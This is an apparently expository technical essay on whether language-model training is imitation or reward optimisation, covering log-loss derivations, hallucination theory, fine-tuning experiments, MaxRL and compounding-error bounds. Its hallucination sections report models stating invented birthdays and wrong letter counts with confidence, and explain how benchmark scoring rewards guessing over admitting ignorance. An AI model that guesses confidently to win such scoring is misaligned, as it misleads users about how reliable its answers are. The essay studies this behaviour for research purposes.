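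Kalai and colleagues are talking about something different from Gao. They call a model calibrated if the total probability it gives to its high-probability outputs matches how often such outputs really occur. If the two didn't match, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the log loss, so training would not have reached a minimum. Gao's complaint is that the written text sounds more confident than is justified by what the model can work out. A model that is calibrated in Kalai and colleagues' sense can still write text that sounds badly overconfident.

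Suppose that biographies always state the subject's birthday, and that the training texts never mention a certain person's. The best prediction gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, for a loss of ln 365, or about 5.90 nats. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but every sample from them states a date without hedging, and 364 out of 365 are wrong. If the model instead put half its probability on "date unknown", which biographers never write, the probability of each date would halve and the loss would rise by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Within the biography, a model that invents a date therefore has a lower log loss than one that sometimes admits ignorance. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

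Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that the training set contains no errors, that the facts follow no pattern, and that some of the recorded answers are "I don't know". Let N be the number of training examples, and let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that receive a real answer exactly once, divided by N. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

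where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays) and δ measures miscalibration. The singleton rate matters because of an old estimate by Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample indicates how much probability belongs to items not yet seen at all.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms lower this bound when the training set is small. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million examples, and close to 20% for billions.

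The theorem applies to any model that fits a distribution over texts, whether or not it writes one token at a time. It supports the view that these errors come from imitating a text distribution with too little data. A birthday is the same in every text that mentions it, so a large enough training set would contain every birthday, and a model that matched D exactly would make no errors in this setting. Kalai and colleagues leave hidden context like that in the doctor's note out of their theory. The patient's temperature was new on the day, so a model that matched D exactly would still invent it.

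Models sometimes hallucinate even when they have the information they need. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A later model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right. One could stretch Gao's argument to cover this, since a person who writes down the answer has usually done the counting off the page. But *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes tests in which models took a faulty shortcut to an answer even though they could state the relevant facts when asked separately. It is hard to attribute those errors to anything writers left off the page.

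Imitation also doesn't explain why hallucinations survive the later stages of training. Gao expected a reward to improve calibration, since an overconfident agent will usually get less of it. Kalai and colleagues show that this depends on the scoring. If a correct answer gets one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero, then guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead lost nine points, answering would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% likely to be right. They also reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

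Hidden information explains well why a base model invents details in the tone of someone who knows them. It explains reasoning errors much less well. Rewards in later training can reduce or encourage this invention.

### The same loss on chosen demonstrations

The derivation also applies to supervised fine-tuning. The starting state is now a prompt and the trajectory is the response. This means log p(s₁) is no longer zero, but it still does not depend on the model, so it drops out as before. The demonstrator is now a set of people or models the developer picked.

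This choice does not remove the problem of hidden information. If the demonstrators answer every question correctly, including some that the model could not have answered, the model may learn to produce an answer even when it has no basis for one. To avoid this, a developer would have to write "I don't know" for exactly the questions that this model cannot answer, so the right demonstration depends on the learner.

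Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on 8,000 facts that it could already state reliably and 8,000 that it could not, and measured its accuracy on other facts it could state before fine-tuning. Accuracy first rose to 93%, as the model picked up the question-and-answer format, and then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy did not fall.

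A learned habit of guessing would explain the results so far, but that habit should form whatever the new facts are about. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by inventing places and assigning them to countries. Some places had names like "Bergadena", made from pieces of real city names, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were city-like, but never by more than 4 when they were random identifiers. In a further test with 10,000 facts, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names became more similar to real ones in the model's internal representations. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference, in which learning that Bergadena is in Greece also moves the model's answer for Milan towards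 Greece.

This is strong evidence against a general habit of guessing as the main cause of these errors. A narrower habit of guessing about anything that sounds like a city would fit some of the same results. Kaplan and colleagues also count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning, so the experiment does not test questions the model could never answer, which are the ones Gao's argument is about.

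Their remedy is also a form of imitation. They trained the model for one pass on facts it could already state, froze a copy, and added a penalty for the KL divergence from the copy's predictions to the model's for the rest of training. The model then had two demonstrators, the new data and the frozen copy. It learned the new facts almost as well as before, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15.

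## How to tell imitation from reward optimisation

Pretraining is provably behaviour cloning, but it could also be reward optimisation, because the same formula can fit both descriptions. Several researchers have correctly rewritten the log loss as a reinforcement learning objective. We still need to check whether training increases the reward in that objective.

### The log loss as a policy gradient

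Suppose a policy picks an action a in a single state s and receives a reward r(s, a). Its expected reward is Σ_a π(a | s) r(s, a). Write ∇ for the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters to raise a quantity fastest. If the reward doesn't depend on the parameters, then

∇ Σ_a π(a | s) r(s, a) = Σ_a r(s, a) ∇π(a | s) = E_{a∼π}[r(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)].

The last step uses the fact that ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π. This formula is the policy gradient. A program can estimate it by sampling actions from the policy, then make each one more likely in proportion to its reward, without knowing how the reward was produced. The simplest algorithm of this kind is REINFORCE. In longer episodes, the sum of the rewards that follow an action replaces r(s, a).

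Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, put next-token prediction into the same form. Let x be the token that follows s in a training text. Pretraining raises log π(x | s), and

∇log π(x | s) = ∇π(x | s) / π(x | s) = E_{a∼π}[ (1[a = x] / π(a | s)) ∇log π(a | s) ],

where 1[a = x] is one if the sampled token matches the text and zero if it doesn't. The log loss therefore has the same gradient as a one-step episode with the reward

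r(s, a) = 1[a = x] / π(a | s).

Suppose the text continues with "mat" and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5. Half of the model's samples match, and each match gets a reward of 2. If the text instead continues with "roof", which the model gives a probability of 0.01, a match gets a reward of 100 but happens on average once in a hundred samples. Averaged over many samples, the updates equal those of the log loss. Actual pretraining computes this average directly, without sampling. Wrong tokens get zero reward rather than a penalty, so they lose probability only because the softmax makes all the probabilities add up to one.

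*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to whole responses and treats supervised fine-tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning. *GFT* (2026) splits the fraction into a fixed reward of one for reproducing the expert's response and an importance weight of 1/π. An importance weight corrects an average taken over samples from the wrong distribution, here the model's instead of the expert's.

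### Why training never raises this reward

The derivation treats the reward as a constant during differentiation, although the reward contains π and changes whenever the model does. Its expected value is

π(x | s) × 1 / π(x | s) = 1

for any policy that gives x some probability. A model with random parameters earns 1, and so does a perfect copy of the writers.

For example, an update might raise the probability of "mat" from 0.5 to 0.6. Under the old reward of 2 per match, the expected reward would rise to 1.2. But the reward for a match also falls to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so the expected reward stays at 1 even though the log loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51 nats. If we included the change in the reward when differentiating the expected reward, the gradient would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

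Splitting the fraction as in *GFT* gives a fixed reward, but the importance weight turns the average over the model's samples back into an average over the expert's responses. The expert's response always matches itself, so the reward is always one, and training again cannot raise it. *GFT* calls this a "degenerate" form of reinforcement learning, which seems fair.

Almost any loss can also be rewritten this way. If F is a smooth function of the action probabilities, its gradient is Σ_a (∂F/∂π(a)) ∇π(a), which is a policy gradient with ∂F/∂π(a) as the reward. *SanSi* (2026) uses this to train a model that chooses among given options. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model had given to the answer it chose. The average update then follows the gradient of the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted and target probabilities.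 The optimum is the target distribution, so the model learns to match a distribution even though the algorithm is reinforcement learning. In three runs, training with this reward reached accuracies of 71.6% to 71.7%, against 71.3% to 72.6% for a supervised loss, and its calibration error was slightly lower each time.

### A fixed reward for matching the text

The obvious repair is to drop the 1/π and give one point for each match. The expected reward can then rise, and training can pursue it. If the writers choose each word with probability D(a | s), a model that draws its own word independently earns

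Σ_a D(a | s) π(a | s)

on average. In the cat example, a perfect copy earns 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. A model that always writes "mat" earns 0.70. The sum is a weighted average of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the model's probabilities as the weights, so no policy can earn more than one that puts all its weight on "mat".

Training on the match reward would move even a perfect copy of D away from D. The log loss changes each word's score, before the softmax, in proportion to D(a) − π(a), which is zero for all three words once the model is a copy. For the same model, the match reward changes the score in proportion to π(a) × (D(a) − 0.54), which is +0.112 for "mat", −0.068 for "sofa" and −0.044 for "roof". Training would therefore keep shifting probability to "mat" until the other two words had almost none.

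The factor 1/π prevents this by making the average reward for a sampled word a equal to D(a)/π(a). If the model gives "roof" too low a probability, say 0.01, the average reward for sampling it is 10, which pushes its probability back up. When the model copies the distribution perfectly, the average reward is exactly 1 for every word, so training favours no word over another.

*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives the log loss from an accuracy reward in image classification, on the grounds that the logarithm is a monotonic function and so doesn't move the optimum. This is correct when every image has one label and the model is flexible enough to get them all right. But the ten cat sentences share a state and disagree about what comes next. The match reward adds up to

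7 π(mat) + 2 π(sofa) + π(roof),

while the log loss corresponds to

7 log π(mat) + 2 log π(sofa) + log π(roof).

Taking the logarithm of each term, rather than of the sum, moves the optimum from (1, 0, 0) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Most web text contains many points like this, where a reader can't be certain what comes next.

### Adjusting the reward during pretraining

Wu and colleagues used their formula to design variations on the log loss. They replaced the reward of 1/π for the correct token with

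(1/π)^((1 − π)^β).

Setting β to zero gives the ordinary log loss. For a correct token with probability 0.5, the usual reward is 2. It rises to about 2.28 with β = −0.25, which is meant to favour precision, and falls to about 1.63 with β = 0.5, which is meant to favour diversity. Other variations keep the usual reward for correct tokens and either give a reward of −0.1 for wrong tokens outside the model's 100 most likely, or +0.1 for wrong tokens within them.

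Changing β alters the optimum less than it might seem. At the optimum for a single state, the writers' probability for a word times the reward for it must be the same for every word. For the cat sentence with β = −0.25, this gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.20 and 0.09, which are very close to the writers' own. This is consistent with perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) ending up at similar values in all the variations. But the entropy of the predictions fell noticeably with β = −0.25, which the single-state calculation doesn't explain.

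Wu and colleagues pretrained five models, with 1 to 20 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. β hardly mattered for the 1-billion model, whose average benchmark score was 31.4% with β = −0.25, 31.6% with the ordinary loss and 31.1% with β = 0.5. The models with 4, 10 and 20 billion parameters then trained on another 100 billion tokens that contained more reasoning, and β = −0.25 did consistently better than the ordinary loss in this stage.

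These three models also went through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The 4- and 10-billion-parameter models pretrained with β = −0.25 outperformed the more varied ones pretrained with β = 0.5, even though a more varied model has more approaches to try. They did better on average accuracy, on majority votes, and on the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. The models pretrained for diversity quickly lost their variety early in reinforcement learning, and their answers became much shorter. Penalising unlikely wrong tokens also helped, especially for the 10-billion-parameter model.

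The reward formula has evidently been useful for inventing new losses, but it doesn't change what the ordinary log loss does. The best of the new losses are still close to the log loss.

### Maximum likelihood with a checker

Taking a logarithm also matters when a program checks the model's answers. Let p be the probability that the model solves a problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with one point for a correct answer, maximises the average of p over all the problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proposes a method called MaxRL, which maximises the average of log p instead. This minimises the average log loss for the event that the answer is correct.

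The two objectives are connected by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and a standard series for the logarithm gives

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Taking gradients on both sides,

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

The first term alone is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the full series is maximum likelihood. MaxRL keeps the first T terms, so it lies between the two. Implementing it takes only a small change to REINFORCE. If 2 of 16 sampled answers are correct, REINFORCE adds up the gradients of those two and divides by 16, whereas MaxRL divides by 2. With N samples, the average MaxRL update equals the gradient of the series cut off after N terms. A refinement that reduces noise lowers the number of terms to N − 1. Sampling more answers therefore brings MaxRL's objective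 closer to maximum likelihood, whereas in REINFORCE it only makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

Each method multiplies the gradient of p by a weight that depends on how often the model already solves the problem. The table gives these weights for three problems, with T = 16 for MaxRL. GRPO, the popular algorithm that Samineni and colleagues compared with fine-tuning, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

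| Success rate | Ordinary RL | GRPO | MaxRL | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Maximum likelihood puts most of its weight on problems the model rarely solves, whereas GRPO weights a problem the model almost always solves as heavily as one it almost never solves.

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where exact maximum likelihood training is possible. Starting from low accuracy, REINFORCE made no real progress even with many samples per image, while MaxRL came close to ordinary log-loss training once it had enough samples. They then trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. It also achieved higher pass@k than both GRPO and the base model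 in 7 of the 8 model-benchmark pairs. When a perfect checker selected correct answers from repeated attempts, MaxRL was between 2.3 and 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, are less convinced that the logarithm is special. They show that REINFORCE maximises p, training on filtered correct answers maximises approximately log p, and GRPO maximises approximately the arcsine of √p. All three functions increase with p, so if the model is flexible enough, they have the same optimum, which is to answer every problem correctly. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function to p, though they allow that the choice may affect how training proceeds. The MaxRL results suggest that it affects training a good deal, at least for models that stop far short of the optimum.

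MaxRL is still not a form of imitation. If a checker accepts both "mat" and "sofa", log p is at its maximum whenever the two words together have probability one, whether the split is 50–50 or 99–1. Imitating the writers would mean matching how often they use each word, including "roof", which the checker rejects. Davis and Recht note that log p is a true maximum likelihood objective only if each problem has a single correct answer.

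### Rewards whose optimum is a copy

It is possible to choose a fixed reward for which the best policy is a copy. Reinforcement learning often adds a bonus for the policy's entropy, H(π), to keep its behaviour varied. If the reward for writing a is log D(a | s), then the expected reward plus the bonus is

E_{a∼π}[log D(a | s)] + H(π) = −KL(π ‖ D),

where KL(π ‖ D) is the KL divergence from the model to the writers, so the best policy is π = D. Without the bonus, the best policy for the same reward would always write "mat".

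Pretraining minimises the forward KL, KL(D ‖ π), while the entropy-regularised objective minimises the reverse KL. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) works out this relation for general rewards. The best policy produces y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/τ), where τ is the strength of the entropy bonus. One can reach this policy by reinforcement learning or by applying the log loss to samples from that distribution.

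Norouzi and colleagues took the second route for speech recognition and translation. Their reward measured how similar an output was to the correct one, so their samples were correct outputs with random mistakes added. Training on these samples worked better than training on the correct outputs alone, and the best settings added so many mistakes that the model rarely saw an unaltered output. In effect, they used a reward to build a demonstrator and then imitated it. As τ goes to zero, the added mistakes disappear and the method becomes ordinary maximum likelihood. *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction* (2018) similarly describes maximum likelihood as policy optimisation with a reward defined by the recorded text.

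This is the most convincing of the equivalences, because the reward is fixed and the optimum is the same. But when the model can't copy the writers exactly, the two directions of the KL divergence can favour different models. Suppose a limited model can do only two things at "the cat sat on the". It can always write "mat", or it can write "mat", "sofa", "roof" and "banana" with probability ¼ each. The forward KL is infinite for always writing "mat" and 0.58 for the four-way mixture, so the mixture has the lower log loss. The reverse KL is 0.36 for always writing "mat" and infinite for the mixture, because none of the writers wrote "banana". The log loss therefore leads to a model that covers everything the writers do but also produces some nonsense, while the reward objective leads to one that keeps to something common and safe.

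Treating pretraining as entropy-regularised reinforcement learning is also difficult in practice, because nobody can compute log D(a | s) for web text. Pretraining has samples from the writers but no way to score a sentence they didn't write. A checker for mathematics problems, by contrast, can score any answer but supplies no samples from the ideal distribution of answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives this lack of samples as the reason reinforcement learning methods for reasoning keep using the reverse KL, even though it reduces the variety of their answers.

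Experiments show this loss of variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compared the two directions in reinforcement learning with checkable answers and found that the reverse KL led to a single style of solution, while the forward KL led to several. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to the reverse KL combined with misspecification, as in the limited model above.

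### Reading a model's scores as expected rewards

Another argument is that a reward can be inferred from the trained model. In reinforcement learning, the Q-value Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If an entropy bonus of strength β is added to the reward, Q is called a soft Q-value, and the optimal policy is a softmax of Q(s, a)/β. A language model also computes its probabilities as a softmax of scores called logits, so one can treat the logits as soft Q-values and infer the reward that would produce them.

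Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that soft Q-functions and rewards correspond one to one in the token-level MDP, under mild assumptions. They conclude that a language model is always optimal for some reward, though this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, write it out as

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′),

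where s′ is the next state and V(s) is β times the logarithm of Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/β). Over a whole response the V terms cancel, apart from one that depends only on the prompt. So the reward for a response is its log probability under the model, times β, plus a constant.

Li, Xu and colleagues also connect this reward to inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward that explains recorded behaviour. They take an established version that uses a fixed set of demonstrations and rearrange its objective into the log loss. A model that minimises the log loss has therefore already solved that inverse problem. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove a similar result for supervised fine-tuning, and argue that fine-tuning therefore learns a reward for each token as well as a policy.

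The recovered rewards have practical uses. On RM-Bench, the reward that Li, Xu and colleagues extracted from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the better of two responses 70.2% of the time, about the same as the best purpose-built reward model in their comparison (70.1%). They also used such a reward to train a mathematics model further, which raised its average score on five benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. Li, Vu and colleagues report gains in following instructions. However, *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* finds that rewards computed from a model's probabilities generalise worse than those of a reward model with its own output layer, even with the same training data and loss, because they depend more on superficial features of the tokens.

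A model can improve by optimising a reward for which it is already optimal because the theory for this second step leaves out the entropy bonus. If the bonus were included, the original model would already be the best policy and nothing would change. Without it, the best policy always gives the most probable response, so a copy of the cat writers would become a model that always writes "mat". This probably accounts for some of the gain in mathematics, where the most probable answer is right more often than a random sample. Li, Xu and colleagues also point out that repeating the process achieves nothing further.

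These results don't show that pretraining optimised the recovered reward. The construction works for any set of logits, including those of an untrained network that outputs gibberish. That network's policy is optimal for a reward that favours its output. The recovered reward is computed from the policy after training, so it can't explain why training produced that policy rather than another. It also isn't the only candidate. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards lead to the same expert behaviour, so even complete knowledge of the expert's policy wouldn't identify the expert's reward.

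Changing only the reward would give better evidence. If someone corrupts the checker's answer key, reinforcement learning on the same problems from the same starting model will produce a different policy. Pretraining has no answer key, so changing what the model learns to write requires changing the texts or the loss.

### A test of four questions

The comparisons so far suggest four things to ask about any training method:

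1. Who generated the data?
2. Do the learner's choices affect what it sees next?
3. Is the score fixed independently of the policy and the demonstrator?
4. What policy is the optimum?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, organise the whole field by the first question, calling learning off-policy if the texts come from elsewhere and on-policy if the current model wrote them. But this distinction doesn't separate imitation from reward optimisation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, usually trains on a fixed collection of response pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. The data is off-policy, yet Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the same reward objective as RLHF.

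The second question differs slightly from the first. In the one-step reading of the log loss, the model samples a token, so in a sense it generates data. But its choice has no consequences, because if it samples "sofa" where the text has "mat", the next state still contains "mat". The third question rules out the reward 1[a = x]/π because it depends on the policy, and log D because it depends on the demonstrator. The fourth question is whether a perfect learner would end up with the demonstrator's distribution or with whatever scores best.

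The table applies the questions to five methods, assuming that the model is flexible enough to reach the optimum and isn't penalised for moving away from the starting model.

| Method | Who wrote the data | Choices affect next state | Independent score | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Authors of the corpus | No | No | Copy of the corpus distribution |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chosen people or models | No | No | Copy of the chosen demonstrators |
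| Filtered self-training | The model, with wrong answers removed | Yes, while sampling | Yes | Only correct answers |
| Distillation | A teacher model, or the student | Only if the student writes | No | Copy of the teacher |
| RL with checkable answers | The model | Yes | Yes | Only correct answers |

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning differ only in whose demonstrations the model copies. The developer optimises by choosing good demonstrations, but the model would copy bad ones just as closely.

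Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model, usually on texts the teacher wrote. This is behaviour cloning with an unusually informative demonstrator, because the teacher can supply its probabilities for every token. If the student writes the texts and the teacher grades each token, the student is learning on-policy, but it is still imitating because it is still trained to match the teacher.

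Filtered self-training is the hardest of the five to classify. The model answers a set of problems, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary log loss. Suppose it solves a problem 20% of the time, and three quarters of its correct solutions use algebra while the others use geometry. Fitting the filtered answers perfectly would make it right every time, with the same 3-to-1 mixture of methods. One can describe this as cloning a demonstrator that gives only the old model's correct answers. Davis and Recht show that if the model draws fresh samples after each update and continues until it has a set number of correct ones, the average update is exactly the gradient of log p, where p is the model's probability of solving the problem. The procedure is therefore also reward optimisation.

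Filtered self-training fits both descriptions, but the checker decides which answers the model trains on, so a different checker would produce a different model. This makes it reward optimisation through imitation. Jiang and colleagues cite a similar result by Qin and Springenberg, that fine-tuning on curated data in general maximises a lower bound on a reward objective. If the model never solves a problem, filtering leaves it no answers to train on, whereas it could still copy a human solution. Davis and Recht note that every method that depends on the model's own correct answers has this weakness.

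Reinforcement learning with checkable answers is the clearest case of reward optimisation. The model's own tokens determine which states it reaches, and the checker's score doesn't depend on how probable the answer was. Any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, however it splits its probability among correct answers, so nothing in the reward preserves the variety that the model picked up in pretraining.

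The KL penalty in RLHF, which ties the policy to its starting model π₀, gives imitation a part in the final result. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof that the optimum is then

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where R is the reward and β is now the strength of the penalty. Suppose π₀ is a perfect copy of the cat writers and "roof" earns one point. With β = 1, the probabilities of "mat", "sofa" and "roof" become 0.60, 0.17 and 0.23. With β = 0.25, they become 0.11, 0.03 and 0.86. In both cases "mat" is still 3.5 times as likely as "sofa", as it was for the writers, because the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

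## How to estimate whether small errors grow over long texts

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on prefixes from real texts and generating from prefixes that the model wrote itself. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, describe the worry that this mismatch makes errors accumulate. Suppose a model writes "the cat sat on the banana". None of the ten writers wrote that, so the training texts contain no example of what comes next. The model is then more likely to make a second mistake, which makes the prefix even less like the training texts. Pomerleau's van had the same problem when it drifted towards the edge of the road.

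### A bound that grows with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell published the standard analysis of this problem in 2010. Let ε be the average probability that the learner makes a mistake at a step, in states that the demonstrator visits, and suppose that each step is worth at most one point. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability at most ε_t. After that it may lose every remaining point, and there are never more than H of those. Adding up over the steps gives

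expected loss ≤ H × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H) = H²ε.

If mistakes had no after-effects, the loss would be only Hε.

Suppose a van gets one point for each step it spends on the road, leaves the road with probability 0.001 at each step, and can never return. Over 100 steps it loses 4.9 points on average, compared with 0.1 if it could return at once. Over 200 steps it loses 18.8 points, almost four times as many. Foster and colleagues note that the bound can't be improved in general, because Ross and Bagnell found an MDP with only three states that reaches it.

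The H² in the bound comes partly from scoring every step. If a text instead gets a single score of at most one point at the end, a mistake can lose at most that point, and the same reasoning gives a loss of at most Hε.

### The argument from exponential decay

Yann LeCun has made a more drastic argument about language models. If each token is wrong with probability ε, the probability that a text of H tokens contains no mistake is

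(1 − ε)^H.

If each token independently has an error probability of ε = 0.001, the chance of making no errors is about 37% over 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% over 10,000. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a similar example, in which an error rate of 1% per token leads to a mistake within 200 tokens more than 86% of the time.

The arithmetic is right, but it relies on several assumptions, including that errors are independent. A model may instead make most of its errors in a few difficult texts. Suppose the error rate per token is 1% in a tenth of all texts and zero in the rest. The average is still 0.1%, but about 90% of 1,000-token texts contain no mistakes, instead of 37%.

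The formula also assumes a constant error rate, although some tokens are much easier to predict than others. A long prefix can make the rest of a text easier to predict, or harder if the prefix is muddled.

The argument also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose instead that a model goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token and, once wrong, recovers with probability 0.05 at each token. The share of the text that is wrong then settles at 0.001/0.051, or about 2%, however long the text is.

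Finally, the formula needs a definition of a wrong token. Bachmann and Nagarajan state it for problems with a single correct response, where any other token is an error. Most writing has no single correct response. Two of the cat writers, picked at random with replacement, choose the same last word 54% of the time. Over ten such choices, they would agree on all ten only 0.2% of the time, even though neither had made a mistake.

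Bachmann and Nagarajan also object that a model may have learned to predict each token very well even if errors pile up during generation. A separate program could check the text as it grows, go back to the last good point after a mistake, and try again. The decay formula describes a model that writes straight through without checking, so it doesn't show that the model failed to learn.

### What the log loss guarantees

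Ross and Bagnell's bound starts from the error rate per step. Foster and colleagues start from the probability of whole trajectories, which is what the log loss measures. They use the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q,

d²(P, Q) = Σ_x (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

where the sum runs over all trajectories x. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. The KL divergence from the cat writers to a model that always writes "mat" is infinite, but the squared Hellinger distance is only (√0.7 − 1)² + 0.2 + 0.1, or about 0.33.

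The first step of their proof is a standard result about maximum likelihood. Suppose the learner picks the policy with the lowest log loss from a set of |Π| candidates, using n recorded trajectories, and that one of the candidates is the demonstrator's own policy. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

d² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

The horizon doesn't appear in this formula. The second step converts the distance into lost reward. Let R be the largest total reward that an episode can bring. For a demonstrator who never acts at random, Foster and colleagues prove that

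J(demonstrator) − J(learner) ≤ 4R × d².

Errors don't multiply here. If the demonstrator and the learner start from the same state, it makes no difference which of them is in control until they first disagree. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same in the demonstrator's states as in the learner's. One disagreement can reduce the reward by at most R, and the log loss keeps disagreements rare.

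With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, the two steps together guarantee a shortfall of at most about 0.015, whether episodes last 50 steps or 5,000.

This is consistent with the decay formula because the two hold different quantities fixed. Suppose the demonstrations are enough to bring the chance of any mistake in an episode down to 1%. That requires an error rate of about 0.0001 per step for episodes of 100 steps, and about 0.00001 for episodes of 1,000. Training can reach the lower rate because each longer episode contains ten times as many actions to learn from. So ε falls as H rises, and (1 − ε)^H stays at 99%. In LeCun's argument, one trained model with a fixed ε writes longer and longer texts. The theorem doesn't cover a model that writes texts much longer than those it trained on.

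The theorem also requires |Π| to stay fixed as H grows. This is reasonable if the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer (the usual network in language models) does. If it had separate parameters for each step, ln |Π| would grow in proportion to H.

Authors' choices look random to a reader, so for text we need the version of the theorem for random demonstrators. In that version, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many demonstrations. The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed for a given shortfall in points grows with length, for a learner that uses the same parameters throughout.

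| Demonstrator | At most one point per episode | Up to one point per step |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts at random | No growth | Proportional to H |
| Acts at random | No growth | Proportional to H² |

So the quadratic dependence on episode length returns when the demonstrator is random and there is a reward at every step. Foster and colleagues prove that no method avoids this in the worst case, including methods such as DAgger that query the demonstrator during training. But if an episode of H steps is worth up to H points, a one-point shortfall matters less in longer episodes. As a fraction of the largest possible reward, the upper bound on the shortfall doesn't grow with length in any of the four cases.

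This simple form of the guarantee is too weak to be useful for a large network. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln |Π| is about 11 billion, and the bound on d² stays above 2, the largest value d² can take, until there are more than 11 billion training texts. Foster and colleagues also give bounds for infinite classes, which can be much tighter. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that length alone doesn't make cloning fail.

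### Experiments with episodes of different lengths

Foster and colleagues tested their theory by training a neural network as an expert and recording its behaviour. They then trained a second network to imitate it, starting from new random parameters. The second network had the same design, so it could in principle match the expert exactly. The researchers trained a new imitator for each horizon and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average reward never exceeded one.

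The imitator's shortfall stayed roughly flat as the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps in both Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure walks by moving its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari game where the player destroys enemies. In BeamRider the shortfall fell slightly, perhaps because longer episodes supply more training data.

The third test was closest to language. A small transformer had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets, closing every open bracket in the right order, and got one point if the result was valid. With the same number of demonstrations, the imitator's shortfall grew as the required completion got longer.

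Foster and colleagues explain that longer bracket strings are harder to complete and require a more complex policy, so ln |Π| grows with H. As a rough measure of complexity, they took the logarithm of the product of the sizes of the expert's weight matrices. This measure rose with length for the brackets. In a simple driving game, both the measure and the shortfall rose only slightly.

This explanation is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. It also makes the theorem less reassuring for text. The walking figure does much the same thing at step 500 as at step 50, but the last chapter of a novel has to fit everything before it, so long texts may be harder to imitate even if errors never compound.

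### When no model in the class is a perfect copy

A language model almost certainly can't represent the whole distribution of web text, so we also need to know what happens under misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues compare the trained model with the best copy that its parameters allow:

d²(trained model) ≤ C × d²(best available model) + sampling error.

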